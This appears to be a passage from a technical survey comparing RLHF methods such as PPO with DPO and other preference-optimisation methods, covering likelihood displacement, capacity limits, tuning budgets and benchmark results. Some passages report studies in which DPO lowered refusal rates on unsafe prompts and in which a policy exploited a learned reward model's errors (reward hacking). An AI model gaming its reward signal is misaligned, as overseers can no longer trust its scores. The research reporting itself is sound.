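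Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" both gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained most.

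For longer responses, their analysis uses the hidden embeddings at every token. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A higher score predicts more displacement. The researchers trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The probability of the chosen responses fell further after training on sets with higher scores, and rose after training on sets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not usefully predict displacement. Pairs with a longer rejected response tended to have high scores.

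DPO can make a model refuse unsafe requests less often even when refusals are labelled as the preferred responses. "Unintentional Unalignment" reports an experiment in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and each model was then trained on its own pairs. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and compliant answers became more likely.

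Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss also kept the rate from dropping, but raised it less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the problem back. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs would leave a team with few labels very little to train on, so it would be better to collect pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer from the start.

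The models had written these responses themselves, so sampling from the starting model once isn't enough to prevent displacement. RLHF might do better, because a policy that started to comply would generate harmful answers during training, and the reward model could give them low scores. But Razin and colleagues didn't test RLHF, and a reward model trained mostly on pairs of refusals might not score harmful answers reliably.

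A fall in the probability of the chosen responses can be a good sign. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the data contain a bad response and a mediocre one, which is chosen, but not the best one. The three have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10 and are evenly spaced along a line in the model's features, so the preference for the mediocre response over the bad one is evidence that responses further along the line are better. At β = 1, the optimal policy puts 99% on the missing response, and the chosen one falls from 33% to 1%. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the missing response the worst.) In a simulation where responses shared no features, DPO instead raised the average probability of unseen responses without any evidence that they were good.

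### When a model can't represent the right answer

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the methods when the policy model is too limited to represent the optimal policy, the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, or both. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

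One of their examples has two equally good responses, X and Y, and a bad one, Z. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. A limited model must always score Z exactly halfway between X and Y. If X and Y are worth 1 point, Z is worth 0 and β = 0.1, the final values are:

| What is limited | RLHF | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
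| The reward model only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both, in the same way | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When only the policy is limited, raising X above Z forces Y below Z, so DPO can't satisfy both the preference for X over Z and the preference for Y over Z. It gives each response a probability of one third. RLHF uses the correct rewards and optimizes for a high average, so its policy almost always answers X, even though this puts Y below Z. When only the reward model is limited, it can't fit both preferences either and gives all three responses the same score, which leaves RLHF at the reference model. DPO doesn't use that reward model, so its unrestricted policy splits the probability between X and Y.

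Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is limited, and that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is limited. They also prove that the methods perform equally well when the policy and reward model have the same limits, and that either method can do better when the limits differ. Because online DPO trains on new pairs, it can outperform both methods when the policy and reward model have the same limits, but it can't always match RLHF when only the policy is limited.

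Their experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) fit this pattern. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output. With three seeds per condition, RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was restricted, and worse when the reward model or both were restricted. The comparison used online DPO, so it is weaker evidence about DPO on a fixed dataset.

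None of these experiments used LoRA, so any conclusion about adapters is an inference. If a small adapter prevents the policy from representing the best distribution over responses, but the reward model can still represent people's preferences, the theory favours RLHF. But small adapters have matched full fine-tuning in several reinforcement learning experiments, so the limit may rarely matter. Teams that train the policy with LoRA often train the reward model with it too. Both are then limited, and the theory doesn't predict which method will do better.

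RLHF may still have a slight advantage when the two adapters are the same size. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model, because every next-token probability has to be right. An adapter could therefore be large enough for the reward model but too small for the policy.

### Learning from few labels

The same difference in difficulty could affect how many labels each method needs. A reward model scores complete responses, while a policy generates its first token before the rest exists, so the right probability for that token depends on how good the likely continuations are. Suppose people only care whether a two-word response ends in "please". A reward model can represent this with one weight. A policy also has to learn how often each possible first word leads to "please", which takes many more weights.

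Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-token responses. Each token has d features, but only k of them affect the reward for the first token, and the second token's weights are already known. The error is the mean squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps across n preference pairs. A reward model can reduce this error to the order of (k log d)/n, whereas DPO can't do better than the order of d/n.

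If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the share is 5%, similar to the 4.2% to 7.5% that the paper cites for a real reward model. In that case, with a million preference pairs and ignoring constants, the reward model's error is about 0.00035, about a third of DPO's 0.001.

The theorem has little bearing on small datasets, because the lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least on the order of d². This is why the example needs a million pairs. Fitting the reward model also requires a search over which 50 features to use, which becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. For an estimator that a computer can run efficiently, the paper guarantees only the square root of the rate achieved by that search, which in this example is 0.019, worse than DPO's 0.001. The theorem also assumes that few features matter, and the proof doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens.

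Shi and colleagues ran an experiment that is more relevant to small budgets. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, either as a reward model or with DPO, using the same settings for both. As they reduced the number of pairs, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This was true for labels of both overall quality and safety. The result is evidence that a separate reward model uses scarce labels more efficiently. RLHF still has to train a good policy from that reward model, and the experiment didn't test that step.

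Swamy and colleagues make a related argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2026), which Shi and colleagues discuss. They start by asking why RLHF should ever beat DPO, since the responses that a policy generates during RLHF contain no new information about what people want, and turning preference labels into a reward model can only lose information.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response can be easier than writing one. If a simple rule determines which responses are good, the preference labels may be enough to learn that rule even when they aren't enough to learn the whole policy directly. RLHF then only has to search the much smaller set of policies that are optimal for some simple reward. According to Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues' experiments, including tests on Pythia 1.4B, support this hypothesis. If it is right, RLHF should have less of an advantage on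 tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

### Stopping before the optimum

Short runs usually stop well before the optimum, and Shi and colleagues note that DPO and RLHF take different paths even when they have the same solution. The paths can differ greatly, as in the example with responses A, B and C. Suppose each response has its own score and 88% of people prefer A to B, so the best margin is 2. DPO reaches that margin by raising A's score and lowering B's by 1 each at β = 1, or by 10 each at β = 0.1.

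Ten steps of ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 raise the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.27 at β = 1, but only to 0.21 at β = 0.1. The lower β produces less drift here because DPO's gradient is proportional to β, even though a lower β allows more drift at the optimum.

With Adam, β has little effect early in training. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the first few steps each change a score by roughly the learning rate. Five steps at 0.1 raise A to about 0.33 whether β is 1 or 0.1. The two runs separate later, when the run at β = 1 slows down near its optimum and the other continues. A team that tunes β in very short runs could therefore conclude that it hardly matters.

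RLHF can have the same optimum as DPO but a different first update. If the reward model gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 is the same as DPO's. The average reward at the start is 0.9. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the first policy-gradient update changes the language model's scores for A, B and C by an average of +0.22, −0.27 and +0.05, while DPO's first update changes them by +0.38, −0.38 and 0.

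Starting probabilities affect RLHF more than DPO, because RLHF can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. If A had started at 0.002 instead of 0.2, the first RLHF update to its score would be about 80 times smaller. DPO would raise the score as much as before, since the chosen response is in the data. But A would still be rare after a short DPO run, because raising its score by 0.5 makes it only 1.6 times as likely relative to C. With either method, a model whose training stops early still mostly gives the answers it gave at the start.

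Training for longer doesn't necessarily make the two methods produce more similar models. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO overfits more easily than PPO because DPO's KL constraint doesn't restrict the policy during training. When Song and colleagues trained a model with DPO for five passes through the summarisation data, it drifted further from the reference model than one trained with HyPO.

### Chosen responses that are worse than the model's own

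A preference label indicates only that the chosen response is better than the rejected one, not whether it is good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset whose chosen responses score around 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones score around 6. If the model's own responses already score 9, making the chosen ones more likely can make the model worse.

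SFT always has this problem, and so does ORPO through its SFT term. DPO may raise or lower the probability of the chosen response as long as its margin over the rejected response grows, so the result is harder to predict. RLHF never trains the policy to reproduce the chosen responses, so it could still improve a model whose responses score 9, but only if the reward model correctly ranks responses that are better than any in its training data.

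Developers can easily run into this when they fine-tune a strong open model on public data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. When Song and colleagues used DPO to train the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 8.10 to 7.75. However, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, rose from 26.0% to 28.4%.

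Weak chosen responses may explain some of the MT-Bench loss, but probably not all of it. HyPO used the same pairs and scored 8.09 on MT-Bench and 30.7% on AlpacaEval, which suggests that drift also contributed. The paper does not report how much these scores vary across seeds.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose anchored preference optimisation (APO), which controls whether the chosen response should become more or less likely. Writing s_w and s_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, its two main versions are

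L_APO-zero = −σ(s_w) + σ(s_l)

L_APO-down = σ(s_w) − σ(s_w − s_l)

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits data whose chosen responses are better than the model's own. APO-down is for data whose chosen responses are worse. At the start of training, it lowers only the likelihood of the rejected response, because the gradients of its two loss terms cancel for the chosen one. As the gap between the two responses widens, it lowers the likelihood of the chosen response too, but by less than that of the rejected one.

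The researchers compared both versions of APO with DPO, KTO and SFT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. An APO version did best on every dataset. The best result came from pairs in which the rejected response was the model's own and the chosen response was GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it. Training on these pairs improved the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65% and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo.

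The results with these lightly revised pairs do not necessarily conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar responses cause displacement, because the two studies measured similarity differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues counted shared words and edits. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits predicted displacement poorly, so they used the CHES score, which is based on hidden embeddings. A lightly revised pair could have a high or low CHES score, so a team that plans to train on such pairs with ordinary DPO should check whether the probability of the chosen responses falls.

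## Tests of reinforcement learning against direct preference optimisation

In two large comparisons from 2024, both on models from the Llama 2 generation, PPO beat DPO. In later experiments, however, DPO has matched or beaten reinforcement learning when it trains on the model's own responses, and several differences between methods shrink or disappear when every method gets the same preparation and tuning.

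### The 2024 results in favour of PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led on academic benchmarks when successful products such as ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the responses with a reward model that neither method had used in training. PPO scored 0.718, DPO 0.611 and the SFT model 0.532. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

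Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's best results to three implementation details. The first is advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The second is a larger batch than the 64 responses they started with. The third is a reference model that slowly follows the policy by keeping a moving average of its weights. A frozen reference model can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on tasks where the policy has to change a lot.

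They added the details one at a time. The dialogue results are for Llama 2 7B and the code results for Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases. The APPS figures are the percentage of problems that at least one of five programs solved:

| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 |
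| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 |

In dialogue, basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO, so the implementation details made little difference. On code, basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, and it needed at least two of the details to beat that model. Large batches are expensive for a small team because PPO has to generate every response in them. With LoRA, switching off the adapter can give the reference model, but a moving reference model would need its own slowly changing adapter.

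The code tests don't compare PPO and DPO on the same preference data. PPO's reward came from running each program against the test cases. On APPS, DPO trained on the model's own programs, labelled using the same tests, and the 34B model solved 34.2% of introductory problems, fewer than with SFT. On CodeContests, a harder set, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. It solved none of the problems, while PPO solved 22.4% and SFT 15.2%. PPO's advantage on APPS depended on model size. With Code Llama 7B, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems and SFT 30.0%, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that PPO surpasses other methods in all cases.

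The safety results are harder to interpret. SafeRLHF is a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues ranked pairs of safe responses by helpfulness and all other pairs by safety. They started from a model that had undergone SFT on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time after PPO, but only 55.4% after DPO. Extra SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. But this last step removed every pair ranked by helpfulness, and it cut DPO's helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, compared with 1.69 for PPO.

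In the paper's main safety comparison, the DPO figures match those of this most heavily filtered model, while the PPO figures match those of the model that started from Alpaca. The two therefore seem to differ in starting model and data as well as in method. When both methods start from Alpaca, PPO produces a much safer model than DPO, but the helpfulness gap in the main comparison probably comes from the filtering.

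Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, held more things equal. Both methods started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model with SFT. DPO trained on the same pairs as PPO's reward model, and PPO took its prompts from the same dataset. The averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8, were:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
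| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset. The average improvement was 0.7 points, which Ivison and colleagues call significant. Models trained with PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, perhaps because they were more likely to work through problems step by step, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. They also scored 2.3 points higher on safety on average, but this lead comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, collected from a site where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on that data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on safety than DPO models.

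PPO models also scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language-model judge. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a first-person newsletter account of this work, warns against trusting such scores blindly, describing the PPO models as "extremely yappy" even though they did well on the benchmark's length-adjusted version.

### Data, reward models and prompts

The choice of preference data had a much larger effect than the choice of algorithm. With 60,908 pairs from each source, replacing StackExchange with UltraFeedback raised DPO's average by 4.3 points, about six times PPO's average advantage over DPO. The type of rating also mattered. UltraFeedback rates each response on several separate qualities and also gives it an overall score. When Ivison and colleagues built the pairs from the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score, DPO's average rose from 60.3 to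 61.0, which matched PPO's average advantage without extra training compute.

Better reward models did little to improve PPO's overall average. Moving from a 13-billion-parameter reward model to a 70-billion-parameter one, both trained on UltraFeedback, raised PPO's accuracy on school maths from 53% to 58% but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mix of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. PPO's overall average still fell from 62.2 to 61.6, so a reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well PPO will do with it.

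Ivison and colleagues found that adding unlabelled prompts helped when they targeted a single skill such as maths, but had little or no effect on the overall average. They still recommend PPO with a large reward model for the best overall performance. For a team that can make only one improvement, their results support improving the preference data first, with either PPO or DPO.

### Separating new responses from the loss

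PPO differs from standard DPO both in its loss and in where its training responses come from. To separate the effects of these differences, an experiment has to apply the same loss to a fixed set of responses and to newly generated ones. Sun and colleagues did this in their study of reward-aware preference optimisation, using Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also removed a common source of confusion by using Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B reward model both to label the training data and to score the finished models. This let them measure how well each method satisfied the exact preferences in its data. By contrast, MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much during training that they hardly distinguished a better dataset from a worse one.

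For the fixed dataset, Sun and colleagues sampled several responses from the starting model for each of 120,000 prompts. In the online runs, the current policy generated four new responses per prompt, and the judge scored them. Sun and colleagues tested two losses, each with the fixed dataset and online. The softmax loss turns the scores of the four responses into probabilities and trains the policy so that its implicit rewards give the same probabilities. The leave-one-out loss compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. In online training, it is equivalent to RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE.

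The table gives percentage win rates against the SFT model on prompts similar to those in training. Each 8B figure for a trained model is the average of three runs, and each 70B figure comes from one run.

| Training | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, fixed responses | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Softmax loss, fixed responses | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Softmax loss, new responses, known judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Softmax loss, new responses, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
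| Leave-one-out loss, fixed responses | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| Leave-one-out loss, new responses, known judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Leave-one-out loss, new responses, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

With the known judge, new responses improved results for both losses at both model sizes. The softmax loss gained 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, while the leave-one-out loss gained 17.8 and 2.4. The effect of new responses therefore depends on the loss, and the choice of loss can matter as much as the data. With new responses at 70B, switching from the leave-one-out loss to the softmax loss added 7.2 points.

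The online runs got newer text, but the judge also scored every new response, so these runs received much more information about the judge's preferences than the fixed dataset contained. A team can get this information easily if it has a strong reward model or an automatic checker, but not if it has only a set of human-labelled pairs.

### Learning the reward model from the same pairs

Sun and colleagues tested the second situation by training a reward model on the preference dataset and using it for online training in place of the known judge. New responses then gave no advantage. At 8B, the online models won 57.3% of comparisons with the SFT model, while DPO, trained directly on the same pairs, won 70.5%. As online training continued, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the known judge's scores fell. The policy was exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is known as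 reward hacking.

This seems to contradict Ivison and colleagues, who also trained their reward models on the same pairs they used for DPO but found PPO ahead. The source of the pairs may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues sampled their pairs from the starting model, which suits DPO, while Ivison and colleagues used public datasets, which may contain text the reference model would rarely generate. But the two studies also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, models and measures, and nobody has varied only the source of the pairs across both setups.

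Iterative DPO is a compromise between training on fixed responses and training on new ones. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as alternating between generating preference data with the current policy and running DPO on that data. A reward model can label the pairs. Training and generation don't have to run at the same time, so the procedure is practical on a single GPU, although generating the responses still takes time.

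In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, iterative DPO raised the reward from 0.611 to 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap to PPO while still using DPO's loss. However, GPT-4 preferred both versions of DPO to the dataset's chosen responses 55% of the time. On SafeRLHF, four rounds of iterative DPO brought the safety rate to 99.9%, slightly above PPO's, but helpfulness stayed far below PPO's. Training on new responses can therefore account for much of PPO's advantage on one measure and very little of it on another.

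Sun and colleagues also tried repeated rounds, using the known judge and the softmax loss at 70B. In each round, they updated the reference model to the latest policy. Online training generally did better than offline training in each round, but the gap shrank as the rounds went on. After three online rounds, the model won 93.8% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval's prompts, up from 85.5% after one. Some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning may come from repeatedly refreshing the data and the reference model, which is also possible with DPO.

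### A comparison with online DPO

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared a much larger set of algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using more than 3,500 training runs. The abstract counts seventeen algorithms, but the table of win rates lists eighteen. They used an online version of DPO, so the results are not evidence about the usual offline version.

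They measured how often each trained model beat the SFT model on 200 prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, some of the win rates, in per cent, were:

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| Online DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

These results reverse the order of PPO and DPO from 2024, and they fit the idea that PPO's earlier lead owed a lot to its new responses. They are fairly noisy, because with 200 prompts chance can move a win rate by 6 or 7 points in either direction, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at only 70%. GRPO's lead over online DPO on summaries could be luck, but PPO's deficit of 10 or 11 points on both tasks is harder to attribute to noise.

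PPO might have done better with a different search. The search tried 27 combinations for each algorithm, using three learning rates, three strengths of KL penalty and three values of one further setting. For PPO, that setting was the temperature, which controls how randomly the policy samples its responses. The search did not vary batch size, which had the largest effect on PPO's code results after normalisation in Xu and colleagues' study. For many algorithms, the best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so lower values could have changed the ranking.

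Some models earned high rewards but collapsed into repeating one output. Spangher and colleagues print a summary that consists of the fragment "increa" repeated dozens of times. They therefore recommend looking at win rates as well as reward curves.

### Offline methods after the same preparation

Many papers that introduce an offline method report that it beats DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the variation in these results comes from how researchers prepare and tune the models. The paper compared only offline methods, so its results are not evidence about PPO.

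Preparation can make a large difference to ORPO's results. With its usual combined loss, ORPO gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training with only ORPO's preference loss raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Using the combined loss on the SFT model didn't help, giving 13.4%. In a further experiment, scaling ORPO's preference score by a tuned β added 3.5 points.

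Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight methods over at least six values of β and four learning rates. When 3-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, seven methods had win rates between 90% and 93%, and the other had 87%. On general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter results overlapped too much to show which method was best.

A difference did remain on general instructions with larger models. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Pointwise methods, such as APO-zero, push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, and the four pointwise methods scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise methods would have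 a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again scored higher than every pointwise method.

Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that the difference arises because pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Raising the scores of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. A pointwise method can therefore keep adjusting the general level of a prompt's scores, even when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, instead of correcting pairs in the wrong order. The model has enough capacity for both on easy tasks and too little for either on very hard ones, so the difference should appear mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which fits the results.

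The experiments also varied the amount of SFT before preference training. With 10% of UltraChat, about 21,000 conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-dataset performance. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO generally did better than methods without a reference model. This is a reason to use DPO or IPO when a team has only a few thousand demonstrations.

### Tuning as a hidden budget

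A comparison of PPO and DPO can give each method the same number of steps, GPU hours or trial runs, and this choice can change which method wins. One PPO step may involve generating and scoring hundreds of responses, while one DPO step processes a small batch of existing pairs, so matching the number of steps can give PPO more computation. Matching GPU hours corrects for this but leaves less time to tune PPO's settings.

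The number of trials matters most when a method is sensitive to its settings. Take two hypothetical methods whose scores vary across reasonable settings along a bell curve. The sensitive method averages 50 with a standard deviation of 4. The robust one averages 52 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of two trials is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it:

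| Trials per method | Sensitive method | Robust method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 57.5 | 53.9 |

The robust method scores higher when both methods get one or two trials, but the sensitive method scores 3.6 points higher when both get 20. If researchers give their own sensitive method 20 trials and the robust baseline two, they will report an average lead of 4.9 points. A team that runs each method once, without a search, should expect the baseline to do better.

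Now suppose that the sensitive method generates text during training and takes 30 hours per run, while the robust method takes 3. In 60 hours, a team can try 2 settings of the sensitive method or 20 of the robust one. The robust method then scores higher, 53.9 to 52.3. The sensitive method could still reach 57.5, but the search would take 600 hours.

Luck also inflates the best score. If half of the variance in scores comes from seeds and noisy evaluation instead of the settings, rerunning the winning settings from 20 trials would give an average of 53.7 for the sensitive method and 52.9 for the robust one, shrinking the lead from 3.6 points to 0.8. Repeating the winning settings with new seeds takes a few runs and removes most of this bias. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a related check at 8 billion parameters. They compared the average of each method's three best settings, and the pairwise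 methods still scored higher.

Real experiments are also sensitive to tuning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on code, PPO beat SFT only after tuning, so a team that stopped after the basic run would have rejected it. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) found that SimPO, DPO and a length-normalised version of DPO perform similarly at their best settings, but that their performance changes in very different ways as the settings move away from the best. For a team with only two or three runs, a method's typical result is more useful than its best one, but papers rarely report the typical result.

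### What published recipes use

Developers have chosen between the methods partly based on the feedback they had available. Sun and colleagues recommend iterative offline training, with new preference data for each round, to developers who can pay for plenty of human labels, and cite Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Where a strong reward model or an automatic checker is available, they recommend repeated online training, citing Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which used RLOO, and DeepSeek-R1, which used GRPO.

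*Rufus-Air*, an open recipe published in September 2026, uses RLHF for open-ended answers because no program can check whether they are good. Its developers used only the prompts from HH-RLHF, not the human preference labels. The policy generated responses to these prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored them. To keep answers concise, the developers reduced positive rewards for overlong responses.

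*Rufus-Air* also considered prompts from HelpSteer3, which covers more varied tasks, but the reward model did not score the responses reliably. The reward rose slowly, while the language model got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. A small team could copy the *Rufus-Air* approach without buying preference labels or training a reward model, if it has about 16 GB of memory to spare for the frozen reward model. The team would first need to check by hand that the reward model sensibly ranks responses to the team's own prompts.

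## How the starting model and its size change the ranking

Most tests of PPO against DPO start from a model that has already had SFT, and few cover more than two model sizes. In one study that varied the starting model, SFT beat DPO on a pretrained model but lost to it on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. In another that varied model size, the method that ranked last of five at 1.5 billion parameters ranked first at 7 billion.

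### SFT and DPO on pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Thakkar and colleagues (2024) ran more than 300 experiments for *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*. They trained two pretrained models, LLaMA-1 7B and Mistral 7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each, Vicuna v1.3 and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each run used 11,200 examples, in 700 steps of 16.

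The training data came from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Each BeaverTails question has two responses, labeled for whether each is safe and which is better. Harmlessness training used pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, with the safe one as the preferred response. Helpfulness training used the better response as the preferred one, whether or not it was safe.

The table shows the toxicity classifier's scores after training on BeaverTails. Higher scores mean less toxic text. Before training, Mistral 7B scored 1.255 and Mistral Instruct scored 1.273.

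| Starting model | Training data | SFT, QLoRA | DPO, QLoRA | SFT, LoRA | DPO, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Harmlessness | 1.863 | −3.701 | 1.587 | 0.641 |
| Mistral 7B | Helpfulness | 1.571 | −9.375 | 1.261 | −9.369 |
| Mistral Instruct | Harmlessness | 1.981 | 3.520 | 1.975 | 5.117 |
| Mistral Instruct | Helpfulness | 1.145 | 2.170 | 0.862 | 2.206 |
| LLaMA-1 | Harmlessness | 2.008 | 3.364 | 1.739 | 3.204 |
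| LLaMA-1 | Helpfulness | 1.907 | 2.098 | 1.655 | 1.588 |
| Vicuna | Harmlessness | 2.246 | 4.711 | 2.007 | 5.367 |
| Vicuna | Helpfulness | 1.876 | 2.510 | 1.703 | 3.231 |

With QLoRA and harmlessness data, SFT made pretrained Mistral less toxic, while DPO made it much more toxic. On Mistral Instruct, DPO reduced toxicity more than SFT did. DPO did much less harm to the pretrained model with LoRA, scoring 0.641 instead of −3.701. Thakkar and colleagues ran five seeds but don't report the spread for these scores, so the difference between LoRA and QLoRA could come from four-bit storage or from chance.

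The toxicity reversal is specific to Mistral trained on BeaverTails. Harmlessness training with DPO made LLaMA-1, also a pretrained model, less toxic than SFT did. DPO also did better than SFT when pretrained Mistral was trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, scoring 3.199 to SFT's 0.882. But DPO cut the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, from 0.395 to 0.149. Since many of the harmless responses in HH-RLHF are refusals, DPO may have made the model less toxic mostly by making it less able to answer.

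AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, shows a more consistent reversal. After training on BeaverTails, SFT beat DPO on both pretrained models, and DPO beat SFT on both instruction-tuned models. This held in all 16 comparisons, which covered both kinds of training data and both adapter types. With helpfulness data and LoRA, for example, pretrained Mistral's win rate was 8.9% after SFT and 6.0% after DPO, while Mistral Instruct's was 12.3% after SFT and 19.0% after DPO. After training on HH-RLHF, DPO again won every comparison on the instruction-tuned models, but each method won two on the pretrained models.

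### Why DPO did badly on pretrained Mistral

DPO uses the model it trains as its own reward model, and Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can't represent the reward well enough, especially for harmlessness. Not all of their results fit this explanation. They describe LLaMA-1 as a relatively weak base model, but in three of the four BeaverTails runs where DPO made Mistral more toxic, it made LLaMA-1 less toxic and beat SFT. DPO's implicit reward also starts at zero for every response, whatever the starting model, so training doesn't have to undo a wrong reward in a pretrained model.

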